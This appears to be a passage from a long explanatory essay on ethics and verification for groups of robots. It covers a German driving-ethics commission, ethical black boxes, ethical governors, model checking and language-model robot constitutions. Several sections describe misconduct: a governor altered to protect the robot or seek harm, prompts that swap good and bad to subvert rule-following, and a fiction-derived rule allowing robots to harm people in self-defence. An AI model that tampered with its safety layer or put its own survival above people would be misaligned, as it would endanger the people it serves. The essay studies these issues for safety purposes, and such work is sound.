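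Jemielniak's law doesn't apply to the corridor accident, because neither robot pretended to be a person. Groups of robots are more at risk from machines that impersonate other machines, for example by forging their position reports, and his law doesn't forbid that. He does mention one group problem, networks of bots that make a political opinion look more popular than it is. This tactic would mostly stop working if every bot had to identify itself.

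### Official guidance for connected vehicles

Robots that share a space have much in common with self-driving cars. In 2016 the German transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, led by a former constitutional judge, to write guidelines for self-driving cars that exchange data. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. The government adopted an action plan to implement them in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

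One proposed rule is that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who have no part in the traffic. The robots in the corridor didn't choose to sacrifice the visitor, but the rule is a good reason to make robots stop instead of swerving when someone is standing nearby.

The commission also forbade programmers to trade one person's life against another's or to choose victims by features such as age or sex. It couldn't fully agree on cases in which several people are already in danger and the only choice is whom to save, though it thought that saving as many as possible would be reasonable. The same problem arises when a fleet has to decide which robot rescues whom.

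On shared data, the commission went into more detail than any of the short lists. It named ten places in a connected traffic system where something can go wrong, from the driver to the map supplier, with the parties who may be responsible for each. Its division of duties runs roughly as follows:

- Manufacturers are responsible for the content and quality of the safety-related data that their vehicles exchange through the network, including data they get from other companies.
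- Telecommunications companies could be responsible for delivering the data reliably, within whatever guarantees they have given.
- Suppliers could certify their data, and messages between vehicles should come with a stated maximum delay and a statement of how reliable that figure is.

Under this division, the hospital's network operator bears some responsibility if it guaranteed delivery within 0.1 seconds and the message took 0.4. If nobody guaranteed anything, the cleaning robot's maker should have allowed for late messages. But the network operator may be the hospital itself, which also owns the other robot. For messages that pass directly between vehicles, the commission's list gives the manufacturers, but doesn't specify whether the sender's or the receiver's is responsible for a bad message.

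The commission had doubts about connecting everything. It considered complete central control of traffic ethically questionable unless the system could safely rule out total surveillance of road users and manipulation of their vehicles. It also suggested that a car should be able to keep its driver safe without an outside connection.

Three years later, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by experts advising the European Commission, concentrated on how to share out responsibility. It recommended a shared map of obligations, so that every person and organisation knows who has to do what. After a crash, those involved should have a duty to explain their part in it, and somewhere to do so. Blame should be fair, with neither impunity nor scapegoats.

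Their recommendation on compensation would probably help the visitor most. Insurance or a "no fault" scheme could pay him before anyone had worked out who was to blame, and the hospital and the cleaning company could argue about the 0.4 seconds afterwards. Under a no-fault scheme, though, owners have less reason to prevent accidents, because a common fund pays for them. The fund could deal with this by charging higher premiums for robots, or combinations of robots, that cause more injuries.

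### Should the robots reason about ethics themselves?

Boden and colleagues objected that Asimov's laws tell robots how to behave as though they were people, when only people can be the subjects of law. A robot has no money to pay a visitor it injures and no career to lose. If the duty not to injure the visitor belonged to the robot, its maker could blame the robot and accept no responsibility. Murphy and Woods pointed out that companies already tend to blame accidents on human error, even when the machine was running on its own.

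The reply is that a duty on the designer doesn't determine what the robot should do when the visitor steps back. Somebody has to program a response, and any response means choosing whom to put at risk. When Winfield's team left out a rule for choosing between two people in danger, their robot often saved neither.

In *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, Barthelmess and Furbach (2014) argue that a machine can protect people without built-in ethical rules. A car that brakes when it detects an obstacle does roughly what the First Law requires without being programmed with that law. They think the urgent need is for rules about how people use robots, and their main example is armed drones. Their argument is convincing as long as designers can predict the dangers. Engineers have always expected cars to meet obstacles, but they may not have expected a man frightened by one robot to move into the path of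 another.

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, argues in The Conversation's *Beyond Asimov* that no simple fixed list of rules, whether Asimov's laws or the Ten Commandments, can be adequate for a complex society. He concludes that robots will have to learn how to behave, as children do. Simple rules would cover emergencies, such as a child running into traffic, when there is no time to weigh costs and benefits. Afterwards the robot would get feedback, consider whether it had responded well, and improve the rule. It would also need to explain its decisions and understand criticism of them.

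A robot that learns from mistakes has to make some, possibly near people. The German commission allowed self-learning systems in safety functions only if they met the safety requirements, and judged that in 2017 they could not yet be used for anything directly relevant to safety. Kuipers also wants people to withhold power from a robot until it has handled a wide enough range of situations well.

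Kuipers distinguishes between behaving well and taking responsibility, and thinks only competent adult humans can fully take responsibility. Both sides would therefore expect a person or a company to compensate the visitor. They disagree about how much moral judgement a robot should use in situations its designers didn't foresee.

Independent judgement is less attractive when robots work in groups. In a rescue, for example, two robots from different makers could both reason well and still make conflicting choices. In the half second before a collision, a crude rule that both robots share is safer than two thoughtful decisions made separately. Moral judgement could be more useful earlier, when a robot has time to decide whether to enter a crowded corridor.

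### Trust between identical robots

Kuipers also wrote that people give trust slowly, after long experience, and can withdraw it after a single bad decision. Anything a robot does is evidence of how it makes decisions. If several robots are exact duplicates, he points out, trust that one of them earns or loses could extend to the rest.

It is sensible to judge a fleet of identical robots as a whole, because evidence about one applies to the others. If a hundred of them each work for 1,000 hours, hospital staff have 100,000 hours of evidence about all of them. But if one ignores a person on the floor, the hospital has reason to stop all hundred. Once the robots start learning from their own experience, they become different from one another, as the German commission noted self-learning cars would. Evidence about one then becomes a weaker guide to the others.

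Shared trust in individual robots also doesn't extend to combinations of them. The delivery robot and the cleaning robot may both have excellent records, but if they have rarely met in a corridor, there is little evidence about how they behave together. A building with ten models has 45 possible pairs of different models, and some might meet only once a month.

### Responsibility spread over many hands

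Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, reviews research on people who supervise drone swarms in disasters. Supervisors watch a combined picture on a screen and don't steer each drone, so many steps separate a person's decision from a drone's movement. When something goes wrong, everyone involved can blame someone else. The designers can say that they only built an early version, the testers that they confirmed it met the requirements, the managers that they relied on experts, and the operator that the swarm acted by itself. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that someone has been harmed but nobody can fairly be blamed.

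Longo distinguishes four such gaps, following the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision to those involved, or no public body that gives citizens an explanation. There may also be nobody who had the knowledge, ability and motivation to prevent the harm. Compensation from a fund would close none of these gaps, because the visitor would have his money but nobody would have explained what happened or changed the robots.

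Putting a human supervisor in charge of robots often only determines who gets blamed when something goes wrong. Suppose one hospital employee watches 20 robots on a screen. If she divides her attention equally, she looks at each robot for 3 seconds in every minute. She would have almost no chance of noticing a message that was 0.4 seconds late, and no time to do anything about it. Researchers call someone in her position a "moral crumple zone" because she absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash. To be an effective safeguard, a supervisor needs the power to change what the robots do and enough information to know when to use it.

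Longo proposes giving each role a duty that matches its actual authority, along with a way of checking that the person has met it:

| Role | Main duty | How others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Interface engineers | Show the operator how uncertain the data are | Design reviews and tests |
| Operator | Watch the swarm and decide when to intervene | Mission logs and reviews afterwards |
| Commander | Set the goals and acceptable risks, and authorise the mission | Authorisation records and debriefings |
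| Organisation | Provide training, procedures and clear roles | Audits |

A review afterwards should also distinguish between an operator who was overloaded, one who broke a rule, and one who reasonably disagreed with the rule. Longo presents these ideas as working hypotheses. They assume something like a single chain of command, but the hospital and the cleaning company each have their own.

Longo also describes a test that works better when the robots have two different owners. According to a theory of "meaningful human control", a robot's actions should be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and what effects it may have. In the corridor, one engineer may understand the delivery robot and another the cleaning robot, but possibly nobody understands the two together. The hospital could require someone to take responsibility for understanding both together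 before it admits a second company's robots. The hospital is the natural choice for this duty because it alone decides which robots share its corridors.

### Event recorders

Applying any of these principles requires knowing what the robots did. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot should have a device like an aircraft's flight recorder that continuously records the robot's sensor data and internal state. Winfield argues in Robohub's *Back to robot coding part 2* (2021) that investigating a robot accident or near miss is more or less impossible without such a device.

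Winfield's group has built and tested several versions of the ethical black box, including one for the small e-puck robots used in its rescue experiments and one for a robot called MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). Winfield, van Maris and colleagues published the draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). Under the standard, a social robot securely records data from its sensors and motors along with its control decisions. The project considers it irresponsible to deploy a social robot without a recorder, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*.

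The draft was written for the recorder in one robot, but an investigator of the corridor accident would need the records from both. The delivery robot's record would show that it sent a correct message and then hit a man. The cleaning robot's record would show that it responded properly to its latest data and touched nobody. An investigator with only the first record might blame the delivery robot, and one with only the second might not realise that anything had gone wrong.

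Even with both records, the investigator could be misled if the robots' clocks disagree. Suppose the cleaning robot's clock is 0.3 seconds slow:

| Event | True time | Time in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot turns and sends its message | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Cleaning robot swerves | 2.2 s | 1.9 s |
| Message reaches the cleaning robot | 2.4 s | 2.1 s |

According to the records, the message took only 0.1 seconds, and the cleaning robot had already swerved when the delivery robot turned. The investigator would conclude that the network was not at fault and might well blame the delivery robot for turning when it did. Networked robots should therefore record how far off their clocks may be, every message they send or receive, and the version of the software that divides the swerve between them.

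The World Economic Forum (2022) describes a recorder that stores everything a robot acts on, including what it hears and films, and notes that people still have to interpret the record after an accident. In a hospital, such a record would include patients and visitors who had nothing to do with any accident. Boden and colleagues thought that owners should keep personal data only for a limited time, so the hospital might let its robots overwrite old recordings unless someone reports an injury or a near miss.

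A robot's owner may not want anyone to see the record. Baidu and Waymo left basic questions about their stalled robotaxis unanswered, although they presumably had plenty of data. Secure logs make it harder for an owner to alter a record, but they don't stop the owner from withholding it. The German commission wanted an independent public agency to collect the lessons from accidents involving automated vehicles. A similar agency could require the hospital and the cleaning company to hand over both records, and could warn other hospitals that use the same two robots.

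## How can rules be built into a group of robots and checked?

To make a robot follow a rule, someone has to turn the rule into code and then show that the code works. Researchers have done both for single robots in simplified settings. Groups are harder to check because each added robot multiplies the number of possible situations.

### Two constraints for a planner

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, tried to make the First Law precise enough for a planner, a program that looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. In one of their examples, a construction robot obeys an order to fill a pothole and leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy road. Weld and Etzioni didn't try to define harm in general. They let people list conditions that the robot must not spoil, using two kinds of constraint:

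- **dont-disturb(*C*)** means that the robot must never make condition *C* false, even if its orders require it.
- **restore(*C*)** means that the robot may make *C* false while it works but must make it true again by the end, unless its orders require *C* to be false.

Let *W*₀ be the situation at the start, *W*ⱼ the situation after action *j*, *n* the number of actions and *G* the goal. The symbol ⊨ means that the second statement follows from the first, and ¬ means "not". A plan then satisfies the constraints if

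dont-disturb(*C*): when *W*₀ ⊨ *C*, also *W*ⱼ ⊨ *C* for every *j* from 1 to *n*;

restore(*C*): when *W*₀ ⊨ *C*, also *W*ₙ ⊨ *C*, or else *G* ⊨ ¬*C*.

Both definitions apply only if *C* is true at the start, so the robot doesn't have to fix problems that existed before it got its orders.

Suppose a cleaning robot has orders to wash a hospital corridor under two constraints, dont-disturb(the floor is dry or the corridor is closed) and restore(the corridor is open). Washing makes the floor wet, which breaks the first constraint if the corridor is open. When a planner finds a conflict like this, it has four options:

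1. **Disavow.** If the floor was already wet at the start, washing it makes nothing worse, and the robot can go ahead.
2. **Confront.** If washing wets the floor only when the robot's pump is on, the robot can plan to have the pump off.
3. **Evade.** The robot can close the corridor with a barrier before it starts washing.
4. **Refuse.** The planner can drop the washing and look for another way to clean the floor, such as sweeping. If there is none, the robot refuses the order.

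Say the robot puts up a barrier and washes the floor. The restore constraint requires it to remove the barrier, but the dont-disturb constraint forbids this while the floor is wet, so the robot has to dry the floor first. If it can't, it leaves the barrier up, because dont-disturb ranks above restore.

Checking one action is quick, since the planner only has to compare each of the action's effects with each constraint, but finding a complete plan that passes may take much longer. The planner also makes a safe plan before it plans any tidying up, so it can choose a method that leaves a permanent mess when a cleaner one was available. Weld and Etzioni didn't run into this problem in the cases they examined, because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are easy to undo.

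The constraints leave out the inaction clause. A robot that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, whatever happens to the people around it. Weld and Etzioni considered having the robot also try to stop other people from breaking the constraints, but they expected users to find this extremely annoying. The robot might tidy up while someone was still working, or turn down useful jobs to spend all its time looking for dangers.

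The method also assumes that the robot has complete and correct information, that its actions have predictable results, and that nothing changes unless the robot changes it. Under the last assumption, a wet floor never dries by itself. The assumption fails more dangerously when there is a second robot. For example, a delivery robot with no data about the wet floor might push the barrier aside to get through. The next visitor could then slip, even though each robot's plan satisfied the constraints according to its own data.

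### Ethical governors

Weld and Etzioni's constraints are part of the planner, whereas an ethical governor is a separate module that checks the planner's proposals before they reach the motors. It receives a list of possible actions, usually with the predicted effects of each, and blocks or reorders them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin introduced the idea, and his governor prohibits any plan that breaks one of its rules.

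Blocking works well when at least one plan is acceptable. If every plan breaks some rule, a governor that blocks them all leaves the robot standing still, which may be the most harmful option. A governor that ranks the plans always leaves the robot with one to carry out.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine from the Bristol rescue trials as a ranking governor. Once the simulator has predicted the result of each action, the choice works like this:

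1. The governor adds up the severity scores for people and keeps only the actions with the lowest total.
2. Among those, it keeps the actions with the lowest total for the robot.
3. The robot's ordinary controller picks whichever remaining action takes it closest to its goal.

Putting people first in the list follows Asimov's ranking of the First Law above the Third, perhaps too strictly. Dennis and colleagues point out that their governor can't let a robot save itself from destruction by coming slightly too close to someone, because any harm to a person outweighs any harm to the robot.

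Adding up the scores can also give strange results. In the Bristol example, the penalty is 4 points for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If the robot could save one person only by bumping into three others, the collisions would add up to 12 points, so the governor would let the person fall. A designer who noticed the problem could fix it by raising the penalty for a fall to 1,000 points.

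This governor controlled one robot, so how it would work in a fleet has to be inferred. If every robot has its own governor, each governor receives only its own robot's proposals, so two governors could each approve a stop without detecting that the two robots together would block a fire exit. A governor in the fleet manager could check combinations of actions, but ten robots with five options each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. It also couldn't block any action during a network failure.

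A fleet would probably need both a central governor and one on each robot. The central governor could enforce a few rules about the group, such as how many robots may enter a corridor, while each robot's own governor handled interactions with people nearby.

### Proving that a governor chooses correctly

Testing covers only the cases someone thinks to try. Model checking automatically searches all reachable states of a system to see whether a stated property always holds. If it doesn't, the program returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that violates the property.

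The search is certain to finish only if the number of states is finite, so Dennis and colleagues replaced the laboratory floor with a grid of five squares by five and a hole in the middle. One robot and two simulated people started along one side. At each step, the robot could move to any square in a straight line, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The researchers checked three properties:

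- **The robot always reaches its goal.** The model checker proved this.
- **Nobody ever falls into the hole.** This was false, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and the second person.
- **If a person is in danger and the robot has a safe path to them, that person never falls.** The model checker proved this for both people.

The third result is weaker than it sounds, because the property held without the robot ever having to choose between the two people. The researchers had expected that choice to cause trouble when both people walked towards the hole at once. But the robot's first move always took it to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and from there the hole blocked its path to the second person. A second program calculated that the first person never fell, while the second person fell with a probability of 0.71875.

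Someone who read only the third property would probably not realize that one of the two people falls almost three quarters of the time. An engineer should also check how often the robot can help before relying on a property of the form "if the robot can help, it does".

Dennis and colleagues then checked the governor without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: a person falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, a person is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four. The model checker checked them all and proved that the governor never chose an action that would lead to a person falling into the hole unless every other action would too.

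This proof covers the governor's decision, which depends on predictions that could be wrong. Suppose a robot gets a woman's position from a shared world model, and the data are 0.4 seconds old. They show her walking past the hole, but she has since turned towards it. The simulator predicts that she will be safe whatever the robot does, so the governor lets the robot drive on, and she falls in. The proof is still correct, because the governor chose properly among the predictions it received. Only measurements can show how often those predictions are right.

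The governor also looks only one action ahead. It can approve a harmless move into a place from which every further move hurts someone.

### When the code is right and the rule is wrong

In later work, the researchers gave a governor based on Asimov's laws two or three possible tasks. For each law, the model checker tried every possible comparison between each pair of tasks, with the first better, the second better, or the two equal. It proved that the governor chose a task that violated the Third Law only if every alternative violated the First or Second. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) stress that this shows that the program applies the ranking correctly, not that the ranking matches what people want.

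The researchers' own smart home, for example, could turn on the lights and try to evacuate people. It followed the principle of double effect, an old rule from Catholic theology that, among other things, forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The researchers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity.

If a fire broke out at night, people couldn't see their way out without the lights. The lights were therefore a bad effect that served as the means to a good one, so the rule forbade the plan, and the house would not evacuate people. The program had applied the rule correctly. The researchers at first couldn't agree on how to fix the problem. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate result of having the lights on. Using electricity doesn't itself help anyone escape, so it isn't a means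 to the good effect.

Dennis and Fisher conclude that having the people affected read and approve the rules isn't enough, since many would have missed this problem. They say engineers should also check how the system behaves in specific situations where the right answer is obvious, such as that the house always tries to evacuate in a fire, by day or night. In earlier work, Dennis and Fisher checked that an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing would choose a public road only if no empty field was available.

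A similar check for a fleet might test whether people can still leave every corridor when all the robots in it have stopped. A model of a single robot cannot show this, so the model has to include the whole group.

### Two rovers and a lander

Gordon (2011), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, explains how to combine several robots' plans, using an imaginary mission to another planet. A far rover, F, collects samples and delivers them to an intermediary rover, I. That rover takes them to a lander, L, which also transmits data to Earth. Each machine's plan is a small diagram of states, with rules for moving between them:

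| Machine | Possible states |
|---|---|
| F | Collecting, delivering |
| I | Receiving, delivering |
| L | Transmitting, pausing, receiving |

At every step, each machine takes an action, observes what the others did, and moves to its next state. The combined plan has one state for every combination of the machines' states, so it has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states. One combination links to another if some set of simultaneous actions would take all three machines there. Suppose F is collecting, I is receiving and L is transmitting. If F then delivers while I receives and L transmits, the next combination is F delivering, I delivering and L receiving.

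Gordon checked two properties of the combined plan:

- **P1:** I never delivers while L is transmitting, so the lander doesn't have to take in new data while it sends old data.
- **P2:** Whenever F delivers, L eventually receives.

Both properties hold, though Gordon doubts that most readers could tell this from the diagrams. Checking I's plan alone can't show whether P1 holds, because that depends on what L does at the same moment.

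With more robots, the combined plan grows exponentially. Ten robots with six states each have

6¹⁰ = 60,466,176

combinations, and an eleventh would multiply that by six. Such numbers don't always defeat a model checker. Gordon mentions a system with 10¹²⁰ states that engineers had checked by reducing the search, but many of the techniques for doing this work only on certain kinds of system.

In Gordon's model, the machines move in step and immediately learn what the others have done, but networked robots do neither. If I learns 40 milliseconds late that L has started transmitting, it may already have begun to deliver, and the proof of P1 doesn't apply. An engineer can add late messages to the model, but that makes it much larger. If each of the ten robots also has one message that has either arrived or not, each robot has 12 states instead of six, and the group has about 62 billion combinations.

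P2 also has no deadline, so the lander would satisfy it even if it received the samples a year later. A proof that help eventually arrives would be nearly worthless for a rescue. Gordon left time limits to future work.

### Rechecking after a robot learns

A robot that learns may change its plan after engineers have checked it. A full check after every change could take too long, so Gordon worked out which changes are always safe.

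Removing an action from a plan, or allowing it in fewer circumstances, never requires a new check. For example, if L's transmitter breaks, L can delete "transmit" from its plan. The new plan allows only sequences of actions that the old one allowed, so any property that held for all the old sequences still holds. This is true for any property in Gordon's system, even if each robot has its own plan.

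The safe changes can still leave a plan useless, because a plan that allows no actions at all satisfies every property. Gordon notes that the learning program must separately make sure that the plan remains useful. In a building, engineers would also want to know where the robots would stop when they ran out of permitted actions.

Adding an action can break a property, and so can changing which state an action leads to. In the original plan, if L transmits while I is receiving, L's next state is "receiving". Suppose L changes its plan so that it stays in "transmitting" instead. I may have moved on to "delivering", where it can only deliver. I can now deliver while L transmits, so P1 fails. Gordon proved that this kind of change can't break a property like P1 if the machines all use a single combined plan, but it can if each has its own plan, as most robots from different makers presumably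 would.

When a change does need a check, the program can skip much of the work. For example, three robots with 45 states each have 45³ = 91,125 combinations of states. If one robot changes what it does after one action in one state, the program needs to update only the 45² = 2,025 combinations that include that state. It can start its search from those, because the change can't affect anything that happened earlier.

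Gordon timed this on a Sun workstation from the late 1990s, with three randomly generated plans of 45 states each. The times below are averages over 30 runs and include any work needed to rebuild the combined plan:

| Type of change | Type of property | Robots' plans | Full check | Partial check | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to one entry | "Never", like P1 | Separate | 0.40 s | 0.0018 s | About 230 times |
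| Any change to one entry | "Eventually", like P2 | Separate | 0.77 s | 0.093 s | About 8 times |
| One more action allowed on an existing link | "Eventually", like P2 | One shared plan | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | About 480 million times |

Gordon rounds the last figure to half a billion. That test is so fast because it only compares the new action with those already allowed on the same link, without searching the plan. It never approves a bad change, but half of its verdicts were false alarms about safe changes. Gordon considers this acceptable because the robot can quickly try a different change.

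For a fleet in which each robot has its own plan, the relevant speed-ups are 230-fold and 8-fold. Gordon also assumed that the robots take turns to learn, so two robots changing their plans at the same time would need a way to queue for the check.

### Checking while the robots work

Even a fast recheck needs every robot's plan. A hospital may not have the plan of a cleaning company's robot, and a visitor's robot could arrive without warning. Costantini (2024) argues in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* that checks before deployment are not enough when members can join or leave a group, or when programs learn. She proposes that such programs also check themselves while they run.

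Each of her checks can specify past events, a property that should then hold for a certain time, and a remedy if it doesn't. In a hospital, a check might require a robot to leave a corridor within 60 seconds of entering it. If it doesn't, the fleet manager stops sending other robots in. The check needs only reports of the robot's location, not a model of its plan, so it would also work for a robot from another company.

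Checks of this kind need much less computing than a search through every combination, but they cover only what actually happens. Some also come too late to help, as when a program detects a collision that has already occurred. Costantini cites the view that the biggest obstacle is deciding what to monitor, which was also the difficulty with the smart home.

Position reports could also be too old to show that a robot has just entered a full corridor, which is another reason to apply such limits before robots enter.

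### Turning an ethical layer against people

Vanderelst and Winfield showed in three later experiments that a small change to an ethical robot's software could make it competitive or even aggressive. To help someone, the robot has to predict what the person will do and which outcomes would be good or bad for them. It can use the same predictions to win against the person or make things worse for them.

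The governor that Dennis and colleagues built would be just as easy to alter. Its order of priority is one line of code. Swapping the entries for people and robots would make the robot protect itself first. If someone also made the governor keep the actions with the highest severity for people instead of the lowest, it would steer the robot towards the most harmful action its simulator could find.

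In a fleet that shares software, one update could make this change in every robot. The old proof would not protect against this, because it applied to the old code. A new check would catch the swap, since the altered governor would sometimes choose an action that hurts a person when a harmless one was available. Robots could therefore refuse any update that lacks a signed certificate showing it passed this check. They could also keep the severity scores and the order of priority in memory that nobody can change over the network.

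An update that reached only one robot would cause a different problem, because the other robots' simulators would still predict that it puts people first. Those robots might leave a rescue to it, or keep out of its way when they should block it.

None of these precautions would stop an owner who controls the certificates. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that engineering can't prevent the misuse of ethical robots and recommended legislation. They still favoured building such robots, but warned that doing so without legal safeguards could increase the risk of misuse.

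### A governor that learned from examples

Instead of writing rules by hand, Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a small language model on descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Their governor reads a description of a robot arm's next task and calculates a risk score,

*R* = 0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − *m*) + 0.2*V*.

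Here *p* is the estimated probability that the task is unacceptable, *m* is the estimated probability of the more likely label, and *V* is the variance of the two probabilities. If *R* reaches a set threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task.

The second term is meant to make the governor more cautious when the model's prediction is uncertain. But with only two labels, the variance is greatest when the prediction is certain, so the last two terms largely cancel out. The score therefore depends almost entirely on *p*, and uncertainty makes the governor hardly any more cautious.

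The model labelled about 73% of the examples correctly. It missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable examples, about a third, and wrongly labelled 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones as unacceptable. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut also found signs that it had memorised its training examples, since its errors on new examples grew as training continued.

A governor that misses a third of unacceptable actions can't be the main protection for people near a robot. The researchers intend it to work alongside ordinary safety controls. Even a more accurate governor would need those controls, because a task description doesn't include the fact that someone has just stepped in front of the arm. A second robot's governor would be a poor safeguard against the first one's mistakes if both used the same model.

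The robot tests simulated a single arm. The filter for groups that Batzorig and colleagues proposed has also run only in simulation. In a physical test in 2025, small wheeled robots avoided one another using a barrier function, which does not rank people above machines. A physical test of ethical governors in a group would need at least two robots whose actions are harmful only in combination, such as two that block an exit by stopping side by side.

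## Do written rules work for robots run by language models?

Weld and Etzioni had to translate each rule into logic before a planner could use it. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can be given the rule in plain English. This removes an old objection to Asimov's laws. In 2009 roboticists said they couldn't build the laws into a machine because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?", as Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*.

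Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot to take a cup of tea to bed 4. A language model can use the order and a picture from the robot's camera to write a plan with steps such as "pick up the cup" and "drive to bed 4". Other software turns each step into movements. A language model can also check whether a proposed step breaks a rule. The robot skips any step that the model classifies as breaking one.

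For either job, the rules are ordinary text in the model's instructions, called the prompt. A robot constitution is a written list of such rules, which might include "Do not give hot drinks to children". Anyone who can write a sentence can add a rule, but the rule only influences what the model writes. A model with the hot drinks rule in its prompt can still plan to hand tea to a child. An ethical governor in ordinary code applies its ranking every time, even when the ranking is bad.

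### AutoRT's fleet

Google DeepMind tried a constitution on a real fleet. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, describe a system that ran in four office buildings for seven months to collect training data. It used 53 robots, with more than 20 working at once at the busiest times, and recorded about 77,000 attempts at tasks. One person usually supervised three to five of the mobile robots. Each attempt went roughly like this:

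1. The robot drove to a place with some objects, and a model described what its camera showed.
2. A language model with the constitution in its prompt proposed tasks.
3. A second query, also with the constitution, rejected unsuitable tasks and chose a method for each of the others. One method was remote control by a person.
4. The robot attempted one of the remaining tasks, chosen at random.

The constitution began with three rules adapted from Asimov's. The researchers removed the inaction clause because their robots had a limited ability to act. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, since people might ask for tasks that would damage the robots. Under that ranking, the robot in "Runaround" would have stayed away from the danger instead of walking in circles. More practical rules followed, such as not handling anything sharp, electrical or heavier than a book.

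To test the constitution, the researchers set up five scenes containing things the robots shouldn't touch, including people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. They then counted how many of the proposed tasks were both safe and feasible:

| When the model had the constitution | Safe and feasible tasks |
|---|---|
| Never | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| When proposing tasks | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| When proposing and when filtering | 25 of 30 (83%) |

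The rules helped, but one in six of the tasks that passed the filter was still unsuitable, and the filter also rejected 10 good ones. In a separate check of 64 scenes, it caught only 17 of 31 unsuitable tasks. The other 14 were all meant for remote control, and the human operators refused to do them.

AutoRT gave every robot the same constitution but checked each robot's tasks separately, and none of the rules concerned what several robots might do together.

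### Rules written from pictures

Ahn and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, while Sermanet and colleagues had a language model write theirs, starting from photographs of everyday scenes in homes and offices. The model suggested a way to make each scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. The model then described several situations that could fit the new picture, listed good and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules to prevent the bad ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

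The researchers also used 2023 injury reports from American hospitals. The model turned these into questions from the point of view of the injured person or someone nearby. For example, a custodian has just mopped a school hallway and wants to leave without putting up a warning sign. These questions became part of a test called the ASIMOV Benchmark, but the rules in the constitutions all came from the pictures.

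The raw rules overlapped and sometimes conflicted, so the researchers had the model revise them in two ways. In merging, the model went through the rules one at a time and added a rule to the constitution only if no existing rule covered it and it caused no ethical conflict. In amending, the model invented a situation in which a rule would give a bad result, then rewrote the rule to allow for it. For Asimov's First Law, the model described a robot surgeon that won't operate because cutting the patient would injure him, then amended the law to require the robot to minimise harm.

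To score a constitution, the researchers gave a model a situation and an instruction, and asked whether the instruction violated the constitution. The score is the percentage of answers that matched people's judgements of whether the instruction was undesirable. The researchers then repeated the test with a prompt that told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to stick strictly to its constitution if it had one. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

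| Constitution | Normal prompt | Good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

With a normal prompt, the constitution made little difference. Asimov's laws scored 1.5 percentage points higher than no rules, and the best generated list scored another 2.6 points higher. Most of the advantage appeared when the prompt swapped good and bad.

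Even there, the comparison with no rules isn't quite fair. A model without a constitution can't be asked about violations, so the researchers asked it whether the instruction was undesirable, which is the judgement the prompt had reversed. The comparison between Asimov's laws and the generated rules is fairer, because the researchers asked the same question about both. But they scored 339 constitutions, so luck probably explains part of the best one's lead.

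### Rules from science fiction

Three of the same researchers, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), also looked for rules in stories. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, they asked a language model to recall moments in 824 films, television series, novels and science books when a machine made an important decision. For each moment, the model described the situation, what the machine did, and what else it could have done. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers, and more than 13,000 rules meant to prevent the bad decisions.

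The model worked from memory and sometimes got the plot wrong. For example, it described Skynet, the military computer in *The Terminator*, as attacking humanity to preserve life on the planet, when in the film Skynet is protecting itself. The researchers argue that such errors don't matter for a test of ethics, since an invented dilemma can be just as hard.

One of the more worrying rules, based on the play *R.U.R.*, forbade a robot to start violence against people "unless in immediate self-defense". That would let a robot hurt someone to save itself, which reverses Asimov's ranking of human safety above a robot's survival. When the model merged candidate rules into one list of 128, it rejected 1,446 for overlapping with others and 579 for ethical problems.

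People then marked which answers they would want a machine to choose. The model's choices matched theirs 79.4% of the time without a constitution and 95.8% with one. With a prompt designed to turn the model against human values, the constitution raised agreement from 23.3% to 92.3%. The fictional machines' decisions matched people's wishes only 21.2% of the time, but that is a low standard to beat because the plot usually depends on the robot doing something wrong. The human-labelled part of the test was also small, with 264 answers to 51 questions.

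### Specific and general rules

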